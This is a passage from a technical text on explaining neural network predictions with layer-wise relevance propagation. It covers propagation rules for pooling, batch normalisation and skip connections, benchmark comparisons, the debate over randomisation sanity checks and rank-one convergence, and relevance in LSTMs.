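VGG-16 shrinks the image five times by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. Suppose a block holds activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and its output has a relevance of 6. The simplest rule gives all 6 to the largest activation, as the gradient would. Binder and colleagues instead divide relevance in proportion to the squared activations, which gives 3.86, 1.71, 0.43 and 0. This avoids a jump in relevance when two activations are almost equal. Average pooling is a linear layer with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply and give 3, 2, 1 and 0. Some researchers split the relevance evenly instead, as in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*.

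The original VGG-16 has no batch normalisation, but later versions and many newer networks do. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each neuron's sum, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale $g$ and shift $h$. After training, all these numbers are fixed, so the layer is linear and can merge with the convolution before it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}\, w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{g}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}\,(b - \mu) + h,$$

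where $s^2$ is the variance and $\epsilon$ a small constant. The merged network computes exactly the same function.

Ignoring the normalisation layer instead of merging it can reverse the signs of relevance. Suppose a neuron's inputs contribute 1 and −3, so its sum is −2, and normalisation with $\mu = -5$ and a standard deviation of 1 turns this into 3. If relevance $R$ passes through the normalisation unchanged, LRP-0 divides by −2 and gives the inputs $-0.5R$ and $1.5R$, so the input that raised the neuron's sum gets negative relevance. After merging, LRP-0 divides by 3 and gives the inputs $0.33R$ and $-R$, while the new bias absorbs $1.67R$.

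Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, measured the effect on up to 640 images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They used two composites, which combine LRP-ε in the dense layers with either z-plus or the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$) in the convolutions, as defined in the supplement, Pahde (2023). The table shows their perturbation scores as the area over the curve, where higher is better.

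| Network | Z-plus composite, before → after merging | Alpha-beta composite, before → after merging |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.32 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.25 → 0.33 |

DenseNet gained most, and its heatmaps also became much less sensitive to small changes in the input. It was the hardest network to merge because its normalisation layers come before the ReLU instead of after a convolution. Pahde and colleagues first swapped the normalisation and the ReLU, changing the ReLU's threshold, and then merged the normalisation with the next convolution. EfficientNet's drop shows that merging doesn't make up for an unsuitable rule.

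ResNets, a family of very deep image networks, add each block's input to its output through a skip connection. If a neuron receives 3 through the skip connection and 1 from the block, LRP divides its relevance between them three to one. The addition has no weights, so software that attaches rules to layers can miss it. Pahde and colleagues used an extra conversion step to make it visible to the software. The two parts can nearly cancel, which inflates LRP-0 scores here too.

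Skip connections reduce the shattering itself. In the calculation above, the skip path adds 1 to both factors, so the variance doubles with each layer and the covariance grows by a factor of 3/2. The correlation then falls by a factor of ¾ per layer instead of ½, so after fifteen layers it is 0.013 instead of 0.00003. Balduzzi and colleagues showed that with batch normalisation it falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Even so, in a pixel-flipping test in Samek and colleagues' review, LRP did worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16. They attribute this to ResNet's strided convolutions, which skip positions to shrink the feature maps, as pooling does in VGG-16.

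### How much a composite gains

Kohlbrenner and colleagues scored heatmaps by how much of the relevance falls on the object. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 PASCAL VOC images. Both datasets include a box around each object. The score is the share of positive relevance inside the box, multiplied by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area. A heatmap with evenly spread relevance therefore scores 1, and small objects count for more.

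| Method | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the pixels | 2.716 | 1.902 |
| Composite, α = 1 | 2.664 | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 1.347 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 1.486 | 1.609 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 1.640 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that drops negative values during the backward pass. The composites do best on both networks, while LRP-0 and z-plus swap places in the ranking. Kohlbrenner and colleagues explain that the greater depth of VGG-16 hurts LRP-0, and that the PASCAL pictures, which often show several kinds of object, hurt z-plus. Since the networks and the pictures changed together, the study can't separate the two causes.

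The gain is mostly on small objects. For objects covering at most a quarter of the picture, the best composite put 40% of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 31% for z-plus and 24% for LRP-0. Over all ImageNet pictures, the unweighted shares were 71% for the composite, 70% for z-plus and 63% for LRP-0. Spreading relevance evenly over the picture would put 55% inside the box.

This test assumes that the network bases its decision on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with the mean colour, and covering the object lowered the network's score more. That supports the assumption on average, but a faithful heatmap still does worse on the test whenever the network uses the background.

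Perturbation tests don't rely on this assumption. Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred copies and found that several LRP variants did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In Gibaru and Nyiri's similar test on VGG-16, described earlier, z-plus did far better than LRP-0.

Tests of LRP-ε give conflicting results. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* reports that VGG networks reached only about 2.5% accuracy when shown just the 25% of pixels that LRP-ε ranked highest, the worst result among the LRP rules it compared. In *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), pixel flipping favoured LRP-ε on VGG-16 and the gamma rule on ResNet-50. The results probably differ because the tests measure different things. Deleting a few scattered pixels that the network is sensitive to can lower the score sharply, but those pixels alone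 don't show the object. Integrated gradients had the same weakness in the earlier dog picture.

### Searching for the rules

The best rule depends on the network and the test, so several groups have searched for it instead of following convention. Pahde and colleagues divided VGG-13, which has slightly fewer layers than VGG-16, into four groups of layers and tried six values of $\gamma$ in each, with and without merging, for 2,592 settings in all. The value in the lowest layers mainly determined how stable the heatmaps were under small changes to the input, while the value in the dense layers mainly determined how much the heatmaps depended on the class. Large values of $\gamma$ near the input improved faithfulness, localisation and conciseness, but the best overall setting differed for each measure.

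*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) kept one rule throughout VGG-16 but tuned its parameters separately for each layer. It did this on 64 ImageNet images with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. The tuned alpha-beta rule scored 1.46 for faithfulness, compared with 0.09 for LRP-0 and 0.07 for integrated gradients, and its heatmaps changed least under small perturbations. Tuning LRP-ε made the heatmaps more concentrated but left its faithfulness at 0.06.

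The size of these gains is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, so 1.46 must be on some other scale. They also tuned LRP to do well on the same measures they then used to compare it with untuned competitors. The finding that the alpha-beta rule gains more from tuning than LRP-ε is more credible, since both rules went through the same search.

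*Playing the Network Backward* offers a more systematic set of choices. It describes the backward pass as a game in which two players choose a path from the output to the pixels, one favouring the prediction and the other opposing it. In one version, the paths reproduce the alpha-beta rule. A parameter called temperature, $\tau$, then controls how strongly the players prefer large contributions. For the positive contributions, the shares become

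$$\frac{(z_{ij}^+)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{i'} (z_{i'j}^+)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$, which is the ordinary rule, contributions of 3 and 1 receive shares of 0.75 and 0.25. At $\tau = 0.5$, they receive 0.9 and 0.1. A very low temperature gives all the relevance to the largest contribution, as in max-pooling, and a very high one approaches the flat rule. The temperature therefore connects rules that are separate options in composites. On ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier, a variant of the alpha-beta rule built from this framework put relevance on the object more accurately than all the competing methods.

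### Finding artefacts

A classifier that relies on an accidental clue, such as the copyright tag on the horse pictures, is known as a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) searches for such clues by clustering the heatmaps of many images, so that a group with relevance in the same odd place stands out. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) scaled it up to ImageNet and also applied it to photographs of faces and skin lesions. They reduced the networks' reliance on the artefacts they found, either by adding an artefact to training images of every class or by removing its direction from a hidden layer. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested such repairs with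 few training images and an artefact that almost always accompanied one class. Most repair methods need to know which images contain the artefact, and SpRAy identified them poorly when the features were complex or very few images broke the pattern. Repairs based on explanations still generally worked better than the others. The most reliable one adds to the training data images altered just enough to change the network's decision, and it doesn't need SpRAy's labels.

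Some artefacts have no particular location that a heatmap could mark. In *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) studied a ResNet-50 that detects computer-generated pictures. Its LRP heatmaps looked random, although those of an ImageNet classifier marked the eyes and whiskers of the cats in the same pictures. The researchers then added up the relevance in each of the network's roughly 27,000 feature maps, the sets of neurons that share one filter. With the 114 most relevant maps switched off, the network detected only 3.2% of fakes made by the generator used in training, compared with 96.1% when 114 random maps were switched off. Many of the most relevant maps responded to particular colours.

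## Randomised layers: do the heatmaps depend on the whole network?

Applying the alpha-beta rule in every layer of VGG-16 gave nearly the same heatmap for "tiger cat" as for the dog in the same picture. The top layers of the network tell the two classes apart, so a heatmap that barely changes with the class may not depend on those layers. The randomisation check tests for this by replacing trained weights with random ones and comparing the heatmaps.

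### The check and its first results

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran the check in two ways. The cascading version randomises the top layer, then the top two, and so on until no trained weights remain. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. They applied both to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and to smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing. They compared heatmaps by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without signs, by the correlation of edge directions, and by the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the maps patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

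Gradient saliency passed, because its maps changed as random values replaced the trained weights. So did Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer by weighting each feature map by its average gradient. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed the same at every stage and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, later traced part of this result to a bug in the code. Guided backpropagation does react to random weights in the early layers, but it ignores the last layer.

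Gradient times input gave mixed results. A bird in one photograph was still recognisable in the heatmap after the weights in several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Multiplying by the input makes the image visible in the heatmap whatever the gradient is, so a viewer can easily mistake a bad explanation for a good one.

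Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps still put positive relevance across most of a digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

None of this covered the most commonly used LRP rules, which favour positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues tested those rules and found that nearly all of them fail the randomisation test.

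### How z-plus loses the upper layers

Their explanation treats each step of the backward pass as a matrix. Under z-plus, the relevance of a layer is $R^{(l)} = Z\,R^{(l+1)}$, where the entry $Z_{ij}$ is the share of its relevance that neuron $j$ hands to neuron $i$. The shares are never negative and each column adds up to 1. In the small network at the input $(1, 2)$, $h_1$ splits its relevance evenly and $h_2$ gives everything to $x_1$, so

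$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose a deeper network has ten layers in a row that all divide relevance in this way. We can start with two opposite explanations, one giving a relevance of 2 to the first neuron at the top and the other giving it to the second.

| Layers passed | Starting from (2, 0) | Starting from (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
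| 3 | (1.25, 0.75) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| 10 | (1.334, 0.666) | (1.332, 0.668) |

The gap between the two explanations halves at every layer. After ten layers the product of the matrices is very nearly

$$Z^{10} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.667 & 0.667 \\ 0.333 & 0.333 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.667 \\ 0.333 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A rank-one matrix, which can be written as one column times one row, turns every vector into a multiple of that column. Here the column is (0.667, 0.333), so the inputs get relevance in the ratio two to one whatever the upper layers do. The upper layers affect only the total, and scaling the heatmap for display leaves at most the sign of that total. A negative logit makes the whole map negative. Sixt and colleagues saw such sign flips after randomising the last layer, so they also compared each map with its inverse and kept the higher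 similarity.

In a two-neuron layer, each backward step multiplies the gap by the difference between the shares that the two upper neurons give to the first input, here $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. Z-plus shares lie between 0 and 1, so they never differ by more than 1 and the gap cannot grow. LRP-0 shares can fall outside that range. Here LRP-0 gives $h_2$ the shares 3 and −2, so the difference is $0.5 - 3 = -2.5$ and the gap grows two and a half times per layer. This preserves information from the upper layers, but it also preserves small disturbances, which are the gradient noise that z-plus is meant to suppress. In this example, the contraction that suppresses the noise also removes the information about the class.

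Sixt and colleagues prove that, in general, if a sequence of non-negative matrices converges, the product tends to a rank-one matrix, unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. The columns of the first matrix span a cone of directions. The columns of every later product are non-negative mixtures of these, so they stay inside the cone, and each further matrix narrows it towards a single direction.

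The exception for columns at right angles matters for image networks. Two neurons at distant positions in a convolutional layer share no inputs, so their columns have no non-zero entries in common and are at right angles. Relevance then converges separately in each region of the image and spreads between regions only where the neurons' input patches overlap, whereas a dense layer mixes relevance from all regions at once.

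### What the measurements found

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network trained on small images, using 200 validation images. They first explained a random class instead of the true one, without changing any weights. Methods that converge gave almost identical heatmaps, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods had an SSIM between 0.4 and 0.8. Cascading randomisation divided the methods into the same two groups, and the heatmaps of the converging methods hardly changed even when some convolutional layers were random.

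To see where the information gets lost, they replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down and measured the cosine similarity between the results at each layer. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point the same way, so only the starting vector's scale survives. They used five random vectors per image, which gave 1,000 paths. Every method except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached at least 0.99. Z-plus was among the fastest to converge, and even on the six-layer network its median similarity exceeded 0.999999.

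The theorem covers z-plus, w-squared and z-B, because their shares are never negative. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta > 0$ has negative shares, so the evidence for its convergence is experimental. The rule converged with the usual setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Sufficiently large values prevent convergence but make the heatmaps noisy.

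PatternNet also converges, but because its pattern formula multiplies a weight vector by the covariance of the inputs, which pulls every pattern towards the direction in which the data vary most. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that PatternAttribution converges, and they measured convergence on only one set of patterns. They add that a method meant to recover the signal in the data might even be right to converge to one direction.

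DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference, avoids this convergence because it tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other. A negative weight turns negative relevance above into positive relevance below. Sixt and colleagues confirmed this by testing a version that passed positive relevance only along positive weights and negative relevance only along negative ones. It converged as fast as z-plus. The product of two negative matrices is positive, so the chain of negative weights also loses information from the upper layers.

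Few users noticed the fault because an ImageNet photograph usually shows one class of object, so a map that ignores the class still highlights the right object. Sixt and colleagues also grant that the maps can be useful in some cases despite the fault. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, local low-level features predict the disease and the whole brain is affected, so a heatmap of those features may be all a doctor needs.

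### What composites and contrast repair

Composites use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers, where z-plus would mix everything. Sixt and colleagues found that this partly works. On VGG-16, the composite heatmaps change when the weights are random, and relevance doesn't converge in the dense layers, but it starts to converge as soon as the alpha-beta rule is applied in the convolutional layers. The dense layers determine how much relevance each region of the picture receives, but the details within a region hardly depend on them. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* gives the example of a last convolutional layer with 8 by 8 positions, where the layers above it can only brighten or darken 64 tiles of an otherwise fixed map. This is enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it, but probably not to show which details of one animal are evidence for one breed and which for another.

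The repair fails on ResNet-50. The average-pooling layer between the convolutions and the single dense layer sends the same vector back to every position. The last convolutional layers have only 7 by 7 positions, so a few 3-by-3 filters connect most of the image, and relevance converges globally.

Contrastive methods take another route. Contrastive LRP, from the 2018 paper on contrastive backpropagation, computes one z-plus heatmap for the chosen class $k$ and another for all the other classes together. It divides each by its sum and subtracts:

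$$R = \max\big(0,\; n(R_k) - n(R_{\neg k})\big),$$

where $n$ stands for the division. The result does depend on the class. But in the ten-layer example above, the subtraction would leave 0.001 of the total relevance on the first input and nothing on the second. The display then stretches this remainder to full colour.

Excitation Backpropagation uses z-plus throughout, and its inventors changed only the last dense layer. They compute that layer's relevance shares a second time with all the weights negated and subtract these from the originals, which brings negative relevance into the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues accept that this raises class sensitivity, but they expect the gain to disappear in a network with more dense layers below. They also reject the 2018 paper's explanation that the problem comes from missing ReLU masks and pooling switches.

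### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found that z-plus heatmaps do well when the correct explanation is known, which would be unexpected if the rule ignored the upper layers. Their benchmark asks questions about computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured solids, such as cubes and spheres. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the answer depends on one object, and the program that draws the scene records exactly which pixels belong to it. The benchmark has 10,000 images, 39,761 questions of this simple kind and 100,000 more complex ones.

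Arras and colleagues tested a relation network, which processes pairs of image positions together with the question. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. They scored each heatmap by the share of its relevance that fell on the target object (mass accuracy) and by the share of the object's pixels that were among the heatmap's highest-ranked pixels (rank accuracy).

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
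|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The best version of LRP used z-plus in every hidden layer and z-B at the pixels, as in deep Taylor decomposition. A composite with LRP-ε in the last three layers did as well or slightly worse, and LRP-ε throughout did very poorly. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for every method on the benchmark itself, so all the figures are somewhat inflated, but the gaps are wide.

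This ranking almost reverses that of Adebayo and colleagues, who found that Grad-CAM passed their check and guided backpropagation failed it. Arras and colleagues concluded that randomisation is too different from the real prediction task to support fine comparisons between methods. They suggested that rank-one convergence might matter only in very deep networks, since their 12-layer network showed no harm from it. They also argued that class sensitivity is an overstated goal for ordinary image classifiers. Such a network detects every important feature regardless of class and combines them only in the last layer, so its heatmaps for different classes should be similar.

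Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf tested this directly in the 2022 study of deep Taylor decomposition. They trained the same kind of network to 93.47% accuracy, close to the 93.3% that Arras and colleagues had reached on the full set of questions. They computed 1,000 z-plus heatmaps for the correct answer, for a wrong answer of the same type and for a different question about the same picture. The heatmaps highlighted other objects when the question changed, but did not visibly change when the wrong answer replaced the correct one.

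Sixt and Landgraf attribute this to the network's architecture. Its convolutional layers end in an 8-by-8 grid, and the network attaches an encoding of the question to each of the 64 × 64 pairs of positions. The question therefore affects the activations in the middle of the network. Because z-plus divides relevance in proportion to activations, the heatmap can highlight the right object without information from the layers that choose the answer. They did not test this explanation on its own, but it accounts for both results.

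Both findings can be true because they concern different questions. A heatmap scores well against the masks if it marks the object that the question is about, and "cube" and "sphere" are answers about the same object, so the benchmark does not penalise a map that ignores the answer. Arras and colleagues are right that the heatmaps locate the object well, but the replication did not support their suggestion that convergence needs a very deep network. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone retrained the last layers to report spheres where they had reported cubes, the z-plus explanation would not show the change.

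### The reply by Binder and colleagues

In 2022 Binder and colleagues, a group that included several of LRP's inventors, criticised the randomisation check. In their perturbation test with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants beat the gradient-based methods, but the randomisation check ranks the gradient-based methods higher. The group gives several reasons for distrusting the check's ranking.

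The first concerns noise. For each patch of two heatmaps $A$ and $B$, SSIM multiplies two factors. One compares the average scores, and the other compares the patterns:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + k}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + k},$$

where $k$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and this second factor is almost zero. A "method" that ignored the network and drew fresh random pixels each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so they profit from the same effect, and the check can't separate sensitivity to the weights from plain noisiness.

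The other reasons concern what stays intact when the top of a network is randomised. Write the network as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful heatmap should leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer with five random seeds. The lake surface, the grass and the skin in their photographs stayed irrelevant, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick kept their relevance.

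Large activations also tend to stay influential. Take a group of large activations and a group of small ones, with every large one at least $K$ times any small one, and give all of them random weights with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the small group's contribution matches or exceeds it is at most

$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}} \right),$$

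where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the sizes of the groups. For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. If the small activations are a hundred times as numerous, it rises to 25%. Regions that were strongly active below the random layers will therefore usually dominate the output above them, and the heatmap too. The proof covers only a single neuron, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on examples.

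Skip connections preserve even more. Randomising one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34 left the scores of the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the originals, because the skip connection carried the signal past that layer. The relevance through the skip connection stayed practically the same, while the relevance through the random weights changed but was small. Since the network had changed only a little, a completely different heatmap would have misrepresented it.

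In their reply, Binder and colleagues accept that changing the parameters should change the explanation, and they keep the check as a yes-or-no test of whether it does. They object only to ranking the methods that pass by how much their explanations change. They also admit that perturbation tests are imperfect. They propose measuring change only in the parts of the explanation that ought to change, but this would require separate treatment for each architecture.

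The noise argument weakens one of Sixt and colleagues' comparisons. The similarity of 0.4 to 0.8 for the gradient-based methods may come partly from noise, so it doesn't show that those methods explain the class well. But noise cannot explain a similarity close to 1 between the maps for two classes. That experiment randomised nothing, and the theorem predicts its outcome. The argument about $\phi$ does apply to that experiment, because all classes use the same features, but it can explain only why the two heatmaps share their blank areas, not why they agree everywhere else. Binder and colleagues also ran their VGG-16 example with their composite, so it defends composites more than z-plus in every layer.

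### Does the task matter?

Whether a method passes can also depend on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and trained one network for each object. Heatmaps from the trained networks marked the object that determined the label and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the check. When a single object fills the image, a trained and an untrained network can both appear to highlight it, so some of the original failures may reflect the data more than the method. However, this result doesn't show that z-plus heatmaps depend on the whole network, since the lower layers can supply an object's location.

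### Alignment with the input

Rank-one convergence doesn't explain guided backpropagation, whose backward pass contains negative weights and an extra ReLU. To explain both guided backpropagation and the rules that do converge, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, propose that rules which discard negative terms rebuild the input from the weights of the active neurons.

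If eight weight vectors are spread evenly around a circle and the input points right, the neurons whose vectors point left are off. If the others all receive positive relevance, their vectors add up to one that points along the input, because they lean equally above and below it. In the ordinary gradient, some of them receive negative relevance, and the sum can point elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights, spread evenly in all directions, the result is approximately the input. They also show that alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below. A random network therefore produces a clear picture, and randomising the top layers does little harm to it.

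The proof for z-plus simplifies the rule by treating its denominators as a single scale that disappears when the map is normalised, although every neuron has its own denominator. The experiments on VGG-16 still support the general claim. The heatmap came closer to the input as more layers used a filtering rule, and the effect was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. Weights drawn evenly from a ring worked as well as weights from the usual bell-shaped distribution, but weights drawn from a square, which favours some directions, worked much worse.

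Zheng and colleagues also challenge the earlier explanations with two experiments. In the first, they deleted most of the weights in the top layers instead of randomising them, keeping 0.25% of the input neurons in a dense layer and one row and one column of each convolutional filter. The heatmaps lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against Sixt and colleagues, whose theory, as they read it, implies that no change to the top layers matters. But the theorem excludes matrices with empty columns or columns at right angles, and deleting weights creates such columns. In the example, if $h_1$ could pass relevance only to $x_2$ and $h_2$ only to $x_1$, the gap between the two explanations would never shrink.

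In the second experiment, they propagated relevance from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest 10% of its nonzero activations. The two heatmaps differed when propagation started from a low layer but were the same when it started from a high one. This is a good objection to Binder and colleagues' account, because it shows that large activations can't be the whole reason heatmaps survive randomisation. For z-plus, rank-one convergence also predicts this result, because after enough layers the starting relevance no longer matters.

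### Results from 2026

Current practice mostly follows Binder and colleagues' advice to interpret the check modestly. Sarpong and Commey call it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a given task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which explains a network by writing it as a difference of two convex functions, randomises the last three layers of VGG-16 as a complementary diagnostic and cites the check's shortcomings. *Playing the Network Backward* randomises every layer and compares the maps on 565 images. It still uses the rank correlation of absolute scores, which made gradient times input look worse than it did when signs were kept. Two methods that work by covering parts of the picture gave constant maps on a fully random ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on the picture's parts. The test counts this as zero similarity, which seems fair,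 since a constant map is the correct explanation of such a network.

The finding that heatmaps are insensitive to the class, however, has held up. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the VGG-16 heatmaps for the two highest-scoring classes on 50 photographs. Every rule except LRP-0 ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. This includes the alpha-beta rule and their own Sinkhorn rule, which can use both positive and negative weights to share out relevance at the output layer. They attribute the similarity to the class entering only through the output layer, as Sixt and colleagues' theorem would suggest. Only LRP-0's heatmaps clearly depended on the class, but LRP-0 barely beat a random ranking in their perturbation test.

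## Recurrent networks: LSTM, Mamba and vanishing gradients

The image networks above take in their whole input at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time and carries a summary of what it has read, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The simplest kind computes

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (for text, a list of numbers that represents a word), $h_t$ is the hidden state and tanh squeezes any sum into the range from −1 to 1. The weights are the same at every step. Written out in full, this is a feed-forward network with one layer per step, so a fifty-word sentence makes it fifty layers deep. LRP applies to it, but two problems appear that the image networks did not have. The gradient for early inputs tends to vanish, and the most successful recurrent designs multiply neurons together, which none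 of the earlier rules covers.

### The LSTM cell

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second state, the cell state $c_t$, which serves as a memory. Gates with values between 0 and 1 control it:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g),$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

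Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new signal $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory the cell outputs. The input and output gates have the same form as $f_t$ but their own weights. If one entry of the memory is 2, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new signal is 0.8, the new entry is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 2.2$. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the gates act on each entry separately, so the network can keep one entry unchanged for many steps while it overwrites another.

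### Two causes of a vanishing gradient

In the simple network, the chain rule gives the effect of an early input on the last state as a product with one factor per step:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\, \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

If the factors are mostly smaller than 1, the product shrinks exponentially with distance. A factor can be small because the network forgets or because an activation function is saturated, and the two causes have opposite consequences for an explanation.

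When a gradient vanishes because the memory has decayed, LRP should also assign little relevance to the early inputs. Suppose a memory halves at each step, $c_t = 0.5\,c_{t-1} + x_t$, and receives ten inputs of 1. The final value is 1.998, and the first input contributes $0.5^9 \approx 0.002$ of it. The gradient for that input and its LRP relevance are both 0.002, which is correct because setting the input to zero would lower the output by that amount.

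A saturated unit has a small gradient even when its output is large. For example, $\tanh(5)$ is 0.9999, but the derivative there is 0.00018. If the 5 is the sum of ten inputs of 0.5, gradient times input gives each of them 0.00009, so together they account for less than a thousandth of the output. LRP passes relevance through an activation function unchanged and divides it only at the sum, so each input gets 0.1 and the total is 0.9999. The small gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since removing one of the ten inputs lowers the output by only 0.00016, but it can't explain where the 0.9999 came from.

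Saturation can also make the gradient nearly zero for an input that alone determines the output. Let $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with a first input of 1 and zeros afterwards. The state settles near 0.96. With a first input of −1 it would settle near −0.96, so the state keeps the sign of the first input indefinitely. Yet each further step multiplies the gradient by about 0.17, and after ten steps the gradient for $x_1$ is about $10^{-7}$, whereas LRP assigns the whole output of 0.96 to $x_1$.

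In an LSTM, the direct path through the memory multiplies the gradient by the forget gate at each step. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, show that the same gates appear in LRP. For a cell whose signal depends only on the current input, the relevance of step $t$ is

$$R_t = \Big( \prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k \Big)\, i_t\, g_t \cdot \frac{R_{c_T}}{c_T}.$$

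The product in front is the fraction of the step's contribution still in memory at the end. With forget gates of 0.9, an input fifty steps back keeps 0.5% of its contribution, and with gates of 0.99 it keeps 61%. LRP therefore shares the gradient's decay from forgetting, as it should, but not its decay from saturation.

Relevance can also grow as it propagates backwards. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* trains a linear recurrent network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determines the label. The network is always right, so nearly all the relevance should go to step 80. With the alpha-beta rule at $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$, relevance instead explodes towards the early steps. Some growth is expected because this setting violates the condition $\alpha - \beta = 1$. A small violation may go unnoticed in a fifteen-layer image network, but over a hundred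 steps it ruins the heatmap. Dividing each layer's shares by their sum restores conservation, and step 80 then stands out clearly.

### Saliency that reaches only the last steps

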